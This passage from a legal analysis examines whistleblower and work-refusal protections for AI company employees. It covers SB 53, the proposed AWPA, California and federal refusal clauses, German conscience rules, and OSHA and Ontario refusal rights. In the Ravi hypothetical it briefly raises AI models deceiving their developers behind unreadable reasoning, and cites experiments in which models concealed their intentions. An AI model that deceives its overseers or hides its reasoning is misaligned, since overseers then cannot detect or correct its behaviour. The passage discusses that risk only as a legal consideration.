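The researchers would have trouble showing that they engaged in protected activity if they relied only on conversations with outsiders. Neither SB 53 nor the AWPA lists METR or Redwood Research as a recipient of protected disclosures. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026), wrote that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside safety organisations, and that there probably shouldn't be one. He also wrote that the lack of legal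 protection did not make the dismissals right, and that he would wait for more facts before judging them.

The fact that talking to METR was Korbak's job does little to help him legally. If OpenAI authorised the conversations, he broke no rule simply by having them. But an employer may generally dismiss an at-will employee for how he does his job, and authorisation does not make METR a recipient listed in the statutes. If the AWPA had been law, it might have given him another argument, because it would protect people who assist in "any investigation" connected with a protected disclosure. He would have had to persuade a court that "any investigation" covers an audit commissioned by the company itself, and that the audit was connected with a protected disclosure.

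Their internal advocacy might support a better claim. According to the *Journal*, the three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside scrutiny. If one of them told a manager that a less transparent design would break OpenAI's published safety framework, that warning was probably protected, though a general plea for models that people can monitor probably was not. The public statements do not establish what the three told their managers, so it is unclear whether they could show that their advocacy was protected.

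If they did, the researchers could easily show OpenAI's knowledge and the harm, and the dispute would be about causation. A lawyer for the researchers would point out that OpenAI gave them three different reasons and, in Korbak's case at least, put nothing in writing. Courts often treat vague or changing explanations as evidence that an employer is hiding its real motive. A lawyer for OpenAI would answer that three people can break the same policy in different ways. The lawyer could add that the inquiry reportedly began with a suspected leak of design secrets, which is unrelated to anyone's opinions about safety, and that a research leader had endorsed the researchers' recommendations.

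OpenAI could also cite its April 2024 dismissal of another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak as evidence that it enforces these rules consistently. But Aschenbrenner disputed that allegation too, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. A court would learn more from how OpenAI treated employees who mishandled information but had never raised safety concerns.

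Whether the researchers really mishandled information, the main subject of the public argument, would not decide the case by itself. An at-will employer may dismiss someone because it honestly but wrongly believes she leaked a secret to a private outsider, so the three could lose even if they did nothing wrong. If they did break a rule, they could still win if protected warnings contributed to the decision and OpenAI could not prove that it would have dismissed them for the breach alone.

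An earlier dismissal at OpenAI raises similar problems. Sayidali and colleagues report that in January 2026 the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The launch was a planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to the broadcaster KFGO. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her concerns and that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false".

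Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove her dismissal was retaliation. The contributing-factor test makes the causal link easier to prove than that suggests, because the timing would support her claim and OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed her over the discrimination complaint alone. But she would first have to show that her objection was protected. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover erotica, and section 1102.5 would help only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the launch would break a law, such as one protecting children.

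### How early fraud whistleblowers fared

Employees who brought claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act often lost before anyone examined their employer's motives. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, according to a complaint by Senators Patrick Leahy and Chuck Grassley that Gitau and colleagues cite. The senators, who wrote the act's whistleblower provision, thought the department was reading it too narrowly. In many of the cases, the department reasoned that the act covered employees of a publicly traded company but not those of its private subsidiaries.

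The figures are therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to prove causation. Some of the dismissed claims may have been strong on causation, and others may have been bound to fail for reasons unrelated to subsidiaries. The figures are also out of date, because Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010 and the Supreme Court held in 2014 that it protects employees of a public company's contractors.

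They do suggest what may happen to early claims under an AI statute. Courts have not yet settled who counts as a covered employee under SB 53, and the AWPA has a gap that looks much like the old one for subsidiaries. It protects independent contractors, but probably not a researcher employed by an outside evaluator, because she does not work for the AI company whose model she is testing. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone to whom a company gives access to a non-public system under a written agreement. Their proposal would protect METR's staff when they report what they find at OpenAI, but it would not by itself protect an OpenAI employee who talks to METR.

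### A presumption, an injunction and a day in court

Advocates of stronger protection propose several changes to what happens after a dismissal. All assume that the employee did something the law protects, so none would help Korbak if his conversations with METR were his only basis for claiming protection.

The simplest proposal is a presumption about timing. Gitau and colleagues want the AWPA to copy SB 497, a California law that presumes certain kinds of punishment are retaliation if they come within 90 days of protected activity, unless the employer proves otherwise. SB 53 contains no such presumption. The presumption would spare Ines from producing internal messages to show a causal link, since the company dismissed her a month after she spoke. But a court would often infer a connection from a gap that short anyway, and under the contributing-factor test the company already carries the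 heavier burden once she has shown a connection. So the presumption would matter most when the timing is suspicious and an employee has little other evidence.

Employers object that an employee who expects to be dismissed could file a report to protect herself. They have a stronger argument about safety testers, who may report a dangerous result every few weeks as part of their ordinary work. If those reports count as protected activity, a tester would never be outside the 90-day window, and nearly every dismissal on a safety team would initially be presumed retaliatory. The company could rebut that presumption with good records, so the rule would be a nuisance to employers but wouldn't make testers immune from dismissal. An employer could also avoid the presumption by waiting until the 91st day after an employee's last report to dismiss her.

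Through an early injunction, a court that finds reasonable cause to suspect retaliation could order the company to keep the employee in her job until the case is decided. SB 53 already lets covered employees ask for such an order, and requires the court to consider the effect of the alleged retaliation on colleagues who might otherwise speak up. Gitau and colleagues propose adding early injunctions to the AWPA, based on a provision that lets California's Labor Commissioner seek one on a worker's behalf.

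The employer's case is strongest against reinstatement before the facts are established. OpenAI defended the October dismissals by saying that its work depends on "a high degree of trust". If a court had ordered it to take the three employees back, it would have had to readmit people it suspected of leaking its designs, possibly for months. A court could instead order the company to keep paying an employee without restoring her access. That would protect her income, and perhaps her visa if the company had to keep sponsoring it, but she would have no further part in the argument over whether to release the model.

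The AWPA would also stop companies from enforcing arbitration clauses that employees signed before the dispute arose. Such a clause sends a claim to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Congress is better placed than California to ban these clauses, because the Federal Arbitration Act overrides most state laws that single out arbitration agreements. Congress has already done so for whistleblower claims under Sarbanes-Oxley.

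Employers argue that arbitration is faster and cheaper than a lawsuit, which can matter as much to a dismissed employee as to the company. They can also argue that a public trial over an AI warning might expose trade secrets or dangerous technical details, and Ines's case would involve evidence about how to get a model to help with a biological weapon. The bill would still let both sides choose arbitration once a dispute had begun, so it would remain available to an employee who valued speed or privacy. If Ines's case went to court instead, a judge could seal the test results and still hear arguments in open court about why the company dismissed her.

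## Declining an assignment under existing law

All of those remedies depend on Ines having said something. Suppose she has lost the argument about the release and then declines two assignments from her director. The first is to add a sentence to the company's public report on the model falsely stating that outside experts have tested its safeguards. The second is to prepare the finished model to run on the company's servers, a routine job she has done for earlier releases.

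The sentence would be a materially false statement about a catastrophic risk. SB 53 forbids such statements, so Ines is refusing to help break the law when she declines to write it. Preparing the model is lawful, even if she thinks releasing it is dangerous. Congress has protected refusals to break the law in several industries. It has been much slower to protect employees who refuse lawful work because the work might hurt someone else.

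### California's refusal clause

California's rule on unlawful orders is in section 1102.5, the general whistleblower statute. Subdivision (c), as published by FindLaw, forbids employers to punish a worker for refusing to take part in an activity that "would result in a violation" of a statute, rule or regulation. Ines could rely on it, and so could a colleague in marketing who refused to put the false sentence in a brochure.

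Two other subdivisions are useful in an industry where a few companies hire from one another. Subdivision (d) bars a new employer from punishing Ines for refusing an unlawful task in her last job, and subdivision (h) bars a company from punishing an employee because a family member refused one.

The clause on refusals is still weaker than it looks, because it lacks the "reasonable cause to believe" standard that protects employees who report suspected violations. It protects a refusal only if the activity *would* result in a violation, and a California appeals court has taken that word literally.

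The California Court of Appeal's *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019) concerned Patrick Nejadian, a senior environmental health specialist whose office approved septic systems in rural parts of the county. After a wildfire destroyed a group of homes, the county let owners rebuild without bringing their old septic systems up to current standards. Nejadian thought this violated "the Code". He testified that his director told him to disregard some of its requirements and sign off on a contractor's requests. He declined, and his managers approved the projects anyway. His next performance review was worse, and the county later passed him over for promotion. He sued, and a jury awarded him almost $300,000.

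The appeals court overturned the entire award. It held that an employee who relies on subdivision (c) must identify the specific activity and the specific law. A judge then decides whether the activity would have violated that law, and the jury considers retaliation only if it would have. Nejadian had mostly referred to "the Code" without naming a provision, and the state plumbing code allowed exceptions for buildings destroyed by fire. According to his director, the county's lawyers had also reviewed the policy. The court did not order a new trial, because Nejadian had not shown that anything his superiors wanted from him would break an identified rule.

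That mistake might not have mattered if he had complained without refusing. CalChamber, California's chamber of commerce, cites a 2025 appeals decision, *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, which held that a reasonable report made in good faith is protected even if the employee was wrong about the law. So an employee who reasonably but mistakenly tells her manager that a task is illegal is still protected, but she is protected for refusing the task only if it would in fact be illegal. Advocate Magazine's *Protecting whistleblowers* also treats reporting and refusing as separate protections, though it describes the second as covering activities that "could" result in violations, which is broader than the statute's wording.

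There is some reason to treat refusals more strictly than reports, since a mistaken refusal leaves work undone, while a mistaken report takes some of the employer's time. But stricter treatment puts a lot of risk on an engineer, especially under a statute as new as SB 53. Ines has to decide when her director gives her the task, and a judge will decide perhaps years later, after hearing lawyers for both sides. Suppose the company's lawyers considered the sentence accurate because outside experts had tested an earlier version of the model. If a judge agreed with them, or thought the inaccuracy too small to be material, Ines's refusal would have no protection under subdivision (c).

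Her explanation would still count as a report. Most people who refuse a task say why, and if Ines reasonably believed that the sentence was unlawful, the company could not punish her for telling her director so. The company would answer that it dismissed her for not doing the work, and would then have to prove that it would have dismissed her for that alone. It could probably do so if it had dismissed other people for turning down assignments, but would find it harder if its managers usually gave the task to somebody else.

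### Refusal clauses in federal law

No general federal statute lets private employees refuse unlawful orders. Congress has put refusal clauses in the laws for some industries but not others. The Congressional Research Service's *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (2026) reprints the industry statutes. Its overview, *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024), describes the rule for federal civil service employees.

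| Who may refuse | What they may refuse | Condition in the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Employees of companies that make or sell consumer products | Any activity, policy, practice or assigned task that violates product-safety law | Reasonable belief |
| Employees of food companies | The same, for food-safety law | Reasonable belief |
| Employees in consumer finance | The same, for consumer-finance law | Reasonable belief |
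| Nuclear workers | Any practice that the nuclear statutes make unlawful | The worker has identified the alleged illegality to the employer |
| Railway workers | Violating federal rail-safety or security law, or assisting in a violation | Good faith |
| Most federal civil servants | An order that would require them to violate a law, rule or regulation | None stated |

The clauses on consumer products, consumer finance and food, which Congress enacted between 2008 and 2011, are the most generous. A toy company's inspector who refuses to pass a batch of toys is protected even if she misread the safety standard, as long as her reading was reasonable. All three clauses protect an employee who "objected to, or refused to participate in" the work, so it doesn't matter whether "I'm not comfortable signing this" is an objection or a refusal. They also expressly cover acts that are part of an employee's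 ordinary duties, so an employer can't argue that an inspector who refuses a bad batch is unprotected because she was merely doing her job.

The food statute is also relatively quick on paper, giving the Secretary of Labor 60 days to investigate a complaint. If the Secretary finds reasonable cause to believe the complaint, she issues a preliminary order that can reinstate the employee, and the employer's objections do not suspend the reinstatement. Congress has already accepted, for food workers, the kind of early reinstatement that AI companies would probably resist.

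The nuclear clause is stricter, because an employee has to tell her employer what is illegal about a practice before the law protects her for refusing it. This is sensible, since it gives the company a chance to correct either the practice or the employee. But the clause refers to a practice "made unlawful" by the nuclear statutes. Read literally, it does not protect an employee who reasonably but mistakenly believes a practice is illegal, which is also the defect in California's clause.

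The rule for civil servants has similar wording, but they can combine a refusal with a report. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears their cases, protects disclosing a violation that has not happened yet if the violation is "real and immediate". It reasoned that employees would otherwise have to speak up without protection or wait for the violation and risk taking the blame. Someone who tests AI models for a civilian agency could therefore report an unlawful order as soon as she received it. A tester at the National Security Agency could not rely on this statute, which excludes the intelligence agencies, and neither could Ines, who works for a private company.

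Sarbanes-Oxley, the law on shareholder fraud, has no clause on refusing work. Its text protects an accountant who tells her supervisor about a false entry in the books, but doesn't mention one who declines to make it.

### The clause missing from the AWPA

The AWPA, a U.S. Senate bill, has the same gap. Section 3(a) would protect a worker for giving information to the government or to someone with authority inside the company, and for helping with an investigation or legal action. Suppose Ines's director wanted the false sentence in a letter to a federal agency, where a deliberate lie can be a federal crime, and Ines replied, "I won't write this, because it would be a crime." The bill would protect her for saying that it would be a crime, but the company could try to show that it had dismissed her for refusing to write it.

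The drafters may have inherited the omission. Section 3(a) follows the whistleblower provision in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2021 almost word for word, including its reference to colleagues who can "take any other action to address the misconduct". That provision has no refusal clause, and a money-laundering law can work without one because investigators mainly need information about transactions they can't see. Product-safety law would have been a closer model for a bill about dangerous AI systems, because the employees who know about a defect often also do the work that puts the product on sale.

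In July 2026, Gitau and colleagues, writing for the AI Whistleblower Initiative, noted that the bill "stops short of protecting refusal to do unlawful acts" and proposed an amendment. It would protect a worker for "refusing to obey any directive" that she reasonably believes "would require the covered individual to violate" a federal law, rule or regulation, or a state one related to the development, deployment, operation or use of AI. Another clause would protect anyone who lawfully helps a colleague make a disclosure or pursue a complaint.

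Gitau and colleagues cite the civil servants' statute as their precedent, but their version improves on it by protecting a worker who is reasonably mistaken about the law. It would also cover orders to break state AI laws such as SB 53.

However, the proposed wording applies only if obeying the order would require the *worker* to violate the law, and AI statutes put most of their duties on companies. SB 53's duty to follow the published framework, for instance, falls on the developer, not on Ines. If her director told her to prepare a model whose release would breach the framework, the company would be breaking the law but she arguably would not, so the company could say that the amendment did not cover her refusal.

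California's clause avoids this problem because it covers taking part in an activity that would "result in" a violation, whoever commits it. The railway clause also avoids it by covering assistance in a violation. The consumer-product clause is the best of these versions, and Congress could copy it, replacing the references to product-safety laws with references to AI laws. An engineer could then refuse any assigned task that she reasonably believed to be part of a violation by her employer.

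The amendment also would not protect refusals of lawful work. Under the AWPA, Ines could report that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, but even the amended act would not protect her if she declined to prepare the model because of that danger. Gitau and colleagues do not explain this limit. A clause covering only unlawful work is probably easier to get through Congress, and it spares the courts from deciding when a lawful release is dangerous enough for an engineer to refuse to work on it.

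### Refusing lawful work to protect the public

Congress has asked courts to make that kind of judgement in transport. Some transport statutes let workers refuse work because they fear for other people's safety, not only their own.

A truck driver may refuse to drive if she reasonably fears that the vehicle's hazardous condition will cause serious injury "to the employee or the public". Her fear counts as reasonable only if a reasonable person in her position would see a real danger of accident, injury or serious harm to health. She must also have asked her employer to correct the problem and been unable to get it corrected. Seamen may refuse duties that they reasonably expect to cause serious injury to themselves, other seamen or the public.

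The closest match to Ines's work is on the railways. A worker responsible for inspecting or repairing track, structures or safety equipment may refuse to authorise their use if she believes they are hazardous. She withholds only her approval, and she may be in no danger herself, since the people at risk are on the train. A safety tester at an AI company has a similar job if the company requires her approval before each release.

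The inspector can use this right only if she acts in good faith and has no reasonable alternative to refusing. A reasonable person would also have to conclude that the hazard presents an imminent danger of death or serious injury, and that there isn't time to remove the danger in some other way. Where possible, the inspector must tell the railway about the hazard and say that she won't authorise the use of the equipment until someone repairs or replaces it.

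If the same rule applied to AI, Ines could easily show good faith and give notice, but she would have trouble showing that the danger was imminent. A cracked rail threatens the next train, while her model threatens people only if somebody decides to attack, gets past the filters and succeeds in making a weapon. That could take months, or might never happen. The release is also three weeks away, so the company could argue that she still had time to go to the board or a regulator. The truck drivers' rule would suit her better, because it requires a "real danger" but not an imminent one. She would still have to persuade a court that the filters are inadequate, which is harder than showing that a truck has worn brakes.

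Congress also left railway security staff out of the protection for refusing to work, although they are protected when they report a hazard. This is probably because passengers would be less safe if their guards stopped working. Some AI jobs raise the same problem. If an engineer who monitors a released model for misuse stops working in protest, the public may be worse off, at least until the company finds a replacement or withdraws the model.

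### Professional judgement and conscience

An employee without a refusal clause may turn to the judge-made public-policy exception, which protected Peter Petermann when he refused to lie to a legislative committee. Courts may be less willing to protect an employee who objects to lawful research.

Grace Pierce, a physician who opposed continuing a drug study, sued her employer, Ortho Pharmaceutical. The trial court gave summary judgment to the company, deciding the case without a trial. An appeals court ordered a full trial, but in 1980 the New Jersey Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical Corporation* and reinstated the judgment for Ortho. An AI researcher who objected to a lawful experiment on professional grounds could also lose before trial, however good her scientific reasons were.

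In the United States, an at-will employer can generally order any lawful work and dismiss whoever refuses it. German law restricts which instructions an employer can give in the first place. Gesetze Bayern's *Verpflichtung eines Arbeitnehmers zum Fahren einer "Bundeswehrtram"* (2026), a decision about an employee whose employer wanted him to drive an army-themed tram, summarises the rule. An employment contract often describes the job only in general terms, and the employer fills in the time, place and type of work. The employer must do this with fair discretion, weighing the interests of both sides and taking into account any serious conflict of faith or conscience the employee has disclosed.

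The issue arose in research laboratories long before it arose on the trams. On 24 May 1989 the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes, ruled on drug researchers who objected to a military use of their work. Kort (1990), in *Anmerkung zum Urteil des BAG vom 24.05.1989*, discusses the ruling as one about decisions of conscience and protection against dismissal. The researchers' situation is closer to that of AI engineers than a tram driver's is, because the researchers objected to what other people might do with their work.

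Under a rule based on conscience, an employee avoids some of the hardest questions in American whistleblower law because she doesn't have to identify a violation, estimate casualties or show that the danger is imminent. The rule depends on her own convictions, so two engineers with the same evidence could be in different positions if only one of them had a serious moral objection. The employer must weigh the conflict but need not always accommodate it. Somebody who merely thinks the company has chosen a poor research strategy would probably not have a conflict of conscience.

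### A lawful training run in California, New York and Germany

Ravi is an engineer who starts and supervises training runs at a large frontier developer. The company wants to train its next model with a method that Ravi expects to make the model's reasoning unreadable to people. He fears nobody would then notice if the model began to deceive its developers. No law forbids the method, and the company's safety framework doesn't mention it. On Friday his manager tells him to start the run on Monday, and he says he won't.

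In California, the refusal clause does not help Ravi. Under *Nejadian* he would have to name the law that the run would violate, and there isn't one. If the framework had promised to keep the model's reasoning readable, SB 53 would have made a breach of that promise unlawful. He could then have refused, though his protection would have depended on a judge reading the promise as he did.

SB 53 might protect what he tells his manager about the danger. He would have to be a covered employee, which is uncertain because his main job is training models, not assessing their risks. He would also need reasonable cause to believe that the run posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Even if he met both conditions, the company could say that it would have dismissed any engineer who refused to start a run, whatever the reason. That defence would be weaker if the company had recently excused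 another engineer from a run for an unrelated reason, such as a dispute over working hours.

New York's whistleblower statute would at least protect Ravi for reporting a danger if he reasonably believed it was "substantial and specific". That belief could be hard to justify because he is worried about what an unreadable model might hide. Ines, by contrast, has test results that show what her model can do. Experiments in which similar models had concealed their intentions would help Ravi's case. If he told his manager only that the run was irresponsible, the statute might not protect him, and he could not fall back on the public-policy exception because the state's courts do not recognise it.

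In Germany, Ravi should tell his manager that starting the run would violate his conscience, and explain why. He wouldn't have to prove that the model would be dangerous. The company would have to weigh his objection against its interest in starting on time, and the result would probably depend on who else could do the job. The company would have a much stronger case for insisting if Ravi were the only person able to start the run. If two of his colleagues could start it on Monday just as well, the company would find it hard to justify insisting on him. The duty to weigh his objection doesn't guarantee him other work if none is available.

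## How the right to refuse hazardous work operates

Ravi and Ines want to refuse lawful work because it might harm strangers. Workplace safety law starts from a simpler case, in which a worker thinks a task may injure or kill her. In the United States and Canada, she may refuse the task under certain conditions, and officials have been deciding for decades which refusals qualify.

The leading American case arose at a Whirlpool appliance factory in Marion, Ohio, where a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught parts that fell from overhead conveyors. Maintenance workers cleared the screen by hand and sometimes had to step onto it. Several fell partly through, and one fell to the floor and survived. On 28 June 1974 another worker fell to his death through a section where the company had not yet installed stronger mesh. The company then forbade maintenance workers to step on the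 screen or its frame.

Two of them, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the screen was dangerous. They complained to the maintenance superintendent on 7 July. Two days later they asked the plant's safety director how to reach OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency. He told them they "had better stop and think" about what they were doing, but he gave them the number, and Deemer called that day. The next night their foreman ordered them to do their usual work on a section of the old screen, which apparently broke the company's new rule. When they refused, the company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

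### What a worker has to show under the federal rule

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids employers to punish a worker for using "any right afforded by" the Act, but it does not list a right to refuse dangerous work. The Secretary of Labor added one by regulation in 1973. *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019) gives employees no general right to walk off the job over unsafe conditions. They should normally ask the employer to correct a hazard or ask the government to inspect it, except when they must either refuse a task or risk death or serious injury.

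Whirlpool argued that the Secretary had no power to create this exception. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). The Court thought it would be odd to read a law meant to prevent deaths as forbidding a worker with no other option from escaping danger.

The exception is narrow. *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)* (Garrahan, 2016), a memorandum to OSHA's regional offices, divides it into five conditions, all of which a worker must meet.

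She must refuse in good faith, which means that she really is afraid of the hazard and isn't using it as an excuse.

Her fear must also be reasonable, meaning that a reasonable person in her position would conclude that there was a real danger of death or serious injury. The risk of a sprained wrist is not enough. Garrahan describes a worker who refused to operate a large machine with many blind spots unless somebody helped him avoid hitting people. The employer replied that no other operator had such help, and OSHA eventually dismissed his complaint because he had no reasonable fear of death or serious injury. He was worried about hitting pedestrians and co-workers, but the regulation protects an employee who refuses to expose "himself" to danger.

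Official accounts differ on whether the danger has to be imminent. OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, the agency's advice to the public, tells workers that they must genuinely believe it is. Garrahan tells investigators that it doesn't have to be. The regulation doesn't use the word "imminent", but it does require that there be too little time to remove the danger through the usual legal channels, such as an OSHA inspection.

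OSHA's own staff had been applying this requirement too strictly, dismissing complaints simply because the worker had not called the agency before refusing. One labourer said his employer had assigned him to a forklift he had never been trained to drive, and fired him about ten minutes after he refused. A pipefitter welding inside a building stopped when the power failed because he couldn't see. Garrahan's test is whether the worker had a reasonable chance to call. The forklift driver may not have had one, but a worker who has known about a hazard for a month has had plenty of time.

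The worker must have had no reasonable alternative to refusing, such as a different task or a safer way of doing the same one. Where possible, she must also have asked her employer, unsuccessfully, to correct the danger. Deemer and Cornwell had asked twice. The company had started using a safer method, clearing the screen with raised mobile platforms and hooks, but the foreman ordered them to work in the old way.

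The Whirlpool workers' case fits the time requirement less easily, because they had known about the screen for days and had already reached OSHA. The trial court still found that they had no realistic alternative. Whirlpool did not challenge that finding in the Supreme Court, so the Court decided only that the regulation was valid, not whether it covered these facts.

A worker who doesn't meet all five conditions may still be protected for having complained about the hazard before refusing. Garrahan describes a labourer whose protective equipment was so poor that both his hands became infected. His refusal to work was probably unprotected, but his repeated complaints about the equipment were protected, and OSHA should have investigated whether he lost his job because of them. Such mistakes were common. About 22% of the cases that OSHA's internal review bodies discussed in the 2014 fiscal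 year involved a possible misuse of the refusal rule. If specialists with time to study a file misapply the rule this often, a worker deciding on the spot can't be confident of applying it correctly.

### What the federal rule leaves out

A worker who meets every condition is not guaranteed pay for the time she doesn't work. While drafting the 1970 Act, Congress rejected a "strike with pay" provision that would have let workers stay away from some toxic substances on full wages. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal rule partly because it doesn't require employers to pay workers who refuse. The rule forbids only discrimination, which means treating the worker less favourably than others in a similar position. The reprimands given to Deemer and Cornwell were clearly discrimination, but the court left the trial judge to decide whether withholding six hours' pay was too.

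The rule also does not give a worker the power to make her employer fix the hazard or to get her colleagues out of the area. If a court later decides that she acted unreasonably or in bad faith, her employer may discipline or dismiss her. Even a government inspector cannot close a dangerous plant on the spot. Congress rejected that power as well, so the Labor Department has to ask a federal court for an order.

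A worker who suffers retaliation ordinarily has 30 days to complain to OSHA. The Secretary of Labor is supposed to reach a decision within 90 days, but the department treats that as a target, not a deadline. Correcting the hazard can take far longer. After the death at the Whirlpool plant, the Secretary cited the company and proposed a $600 penalty. A review commission upheld the citation almost five years after the accident, then gave the company another six months to make the screen safe.

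Workers who stop work together have other protections. The Supreme Court noted that the National Labor Relations Act already gives employees a right to strike over safety. Under a separate provision, stopping work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" does not legally count as a strike, so it doesn't breach a union contract that forbids strikes.

### California's rule and the bill that would have widened it

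Section 6311 of the California Labor Code prohibits employers from laying off or discharging an employee for refusing work that would violate a safety law, standard or order, if the violation would create a "real and apparent hazard" to the employee or her coworkers.

California's rule protects workers more than the federal rule does. The hazard doesn't have to threaten death or serious injury, danger to a co-worker counts, and the worker doesn't have to show that there was no time for an inspection. A worker who goes unpaid because of a protected refusal can also sue for the lost wages. In California, Deemer and Cornwell would have had a good claim to their six hours' pay.

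The right applies only if the work would involve a violation. Section 6311 refers to work in which a safety rule "will be violated" and does not mention what the employee reasonably believed. This is much like the wording on unlawful orders that the court in *Nejadian* took literally. If a court read section 6311 the same way, a worker who reasonably refused to enter a trench that looked ready to collapse could lose her protection because the trench turned out to comply with the rules.

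LaShae Sharp-Collins, a Democratic member of the state Assembly, tried to change this in February 2025. In *AB 1371*, a fact sheet for the bill, Sharp-Collins (2025) argued that workers could rarely meet the existing conditions and that most could not afford to refuse without pay. The fact sheet contains no figures for either claim. She also wrote that current law provides no right to refuse with pay, which overlooks the wage claim in section 6311. But her practical point is fair, since workers still have to pay rent while they wait to recover their wages in a lawsuit.

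The California Legislature's *AB-1371 Occupational safety and health* (2025) would have kept the existing test and added an easier one. An employee could have refused a task if she had a "reasonable apprehension" that it would injure or sicken her or a colleague, whether or not the task broke a rule. She would have had to tell her employer about the risk if she reasonably could, and give it a chance to reassure her. If the employer's response was not reasonably calculated to reassure her, she could have stayed off the task on full wages until the employer told her it had removed the hazard and she could reasonably conclude that the serious risk was gone. The employer could have avoided paying for idle time by giving her safe work.

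The new test was stricter than the bill's definition of "injury" suggested. That definition included a cut, but the bill treated an employee as acting in good faith only if a reasonable person would expect *serious* injury or illness. The bigger changes were that employees would no longer need to point to a violation and would continue to be paid during the dispute. Continued pay would have given employers a reason to deal with hazards quickly. But the bill didn't give anyone the job of promptly deciding whether a hazard was gone, so an employer and a worker who honestly disagreed might have had to go to court.

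AB 1371 never came to a vote, so section 6311 remains unchanged. LegiScan's *CA AB1371* shows that the bill went to the Assembly's labour committee on 13 March 2025 and died there on 31 January 2026, with no hearing listed in between. The California Hospital Association opposed the bill as part of a coalition, according to its page *AB 1371 (Sharp-Collins, D-La Mesa)*.

### A refusal in an Ontario hospital

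In Ontario, a government inspector comes to the workplace and decides whether the work is dangerous. The Ontario Health Care Health and Safety Committee's *Guidance Note for Workplace Parties #7 Right to Refuse Unsafe Work* (2026), which employers and unions wrote together, illustrates the procedure with the example of a hospital cleaner who notices a strange smell in a small utility room. Within a few minutes her eyes begin to burn. She leaves, calls her supervisor and says she is afraid to go back in.

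That call is enough to begin a refusal, even if she doesn't mention the law or use the word "refuse". She needs only "reason to believe" that the room is likely to endanger her, and she doesn't have to be right. She then waits in a safe place nearby.

Her supervisor must investigate immediately, with the cleaner and a worker representative present. The representative is usually a member of the joint health and safety committee, which includes both workers and managers. In the example, the supervisor and the representative both notice the smell, but only the representative's eyes sting. The supervisor guesses that somebody has cleaned up a spill, decides that the hazard isn't serious and asks the cleaner to return to work. The Government of Ontario's *The right to refuse work* says that, in the labour ministry's view, a worker is still at work during this stage and is entitled to normal pay.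 It doesn't say the same about the next stage.

The cleaner's eyes are still watering, and she refuses again. She now needs "reasonable grounds" for thinking the danger continues, and the representative's symptoms help provide them. Somebody must call the ministry, which sends an inspector. Until the inspector has finished, the hospital may give her other reasonable work.

An Ontario employer may also ask a second cleaner to do the room, but it must first tell him, in front of a worker representative, that his colleague refused the job and why. He has the same right to refuse. The federal American rule has no such requirement, so an employer there can give the refused job to somebody who knows less about the danger.

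The inspector decides whether the room is likely to endanger the cleaner or anyone else, and gives the decision in writing as soon as practicable. If the room is dangerous, the inspector typically orders the hospital to fix it. If it isn't, the cleaner is expected to go back in.

Hospital staff have a weaker right to refuse work than most Ontario workers. They cannot refuse because of a danger that is inherent in their work or a normal condition of it, or when refusing would directly endanger someone else. An experienced laboratory technologist cannot refuse to handle a blood sample because the patient has an infectious disease, but can refuse to test for a highly infectious virus without protective clothing, training and proper equipment. Unexplained fumes are probably not a normal condition of cleaning. Police officers, firefighters and prison staff also have limited rights, for much the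 same reason that Congress left railway security staff out of its refusal rule.

Ontario lets workers refuse to use equipment that may endanger a colleague, which goes further than the US federal regulation. The right does not cover danger to patients or the public, although an inspector who is called in considers danger to anyone.

### Stopping the work for everyone

Stop-work authority can close the utility room, which the cleaner's refusal can't do. Ontario gives this power to certified members of the joint committee, and two of them must normally act together, one representing the workers and one the employer. They must agree that somebody is breaking safety law, that the breach endangers a worker, and that delay could seriously endanger a worker. The employer then has to stop the work immediately. It can ask for the order to be lifted once it has dealt with the danger, but only the two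 members or an inspector can lift it.

If the two members disagree, either can call an inspector, so the employer's representative can delay a stoppage, but only until the inspector decides. A certified member can act alone only if the employer has agreed to this or the province's labour board has imposed it because the joint procedure wasn't protecting workers well enough. An employer, a worker or a union can complain to the board about a member who stops work recklessly or in bad faith, or who recklessly fails to stop it, and the board can take away the member's certification.

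It makes sense to require more before a stoppage than before a refusal. If the cleaner is wrong about the fumes, the hospital loses some of her and her supervisor's time. A mistaken order to close an operating theatre would be far more disruptive. Ontario forbids hospital staff to stop work where that would directly endanger somebody.

### How often workers use the right

Few refusals reach the authorities. The Ontario Ministry of Labour recorded between 114 and 213 a year in the province's industrial workplaces from 2012–13 to 2016–17, compared with 6,329 to 8,633 safety complaints, or about one refusal for every 43 complaints. Manitoba Workplace Safety and Health's *Workplace Enforcement Activity* lists 10 reported refusals between April 2024 and mid-January 2025. Manitoba's inspectors issued 346 stop-work orders in the same period, so they stopped dangerous work far more often than workers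 formally refused it.

Low numbers are hard to interpret. Supervisors may settle most refusals at the first stage, in which case nobody calls the ministry and the right is working well. Workers may also face few serious dangers, or be too frightened to refuse. The American figures don't settle the question either, because they leave out every refusal that didn't lead to a complaint. Garrahan reports that OSHA closed 165 retaliation complaints in the 2014 fiscal year, and 138 the year after, because the worker's refusal was unprotected.

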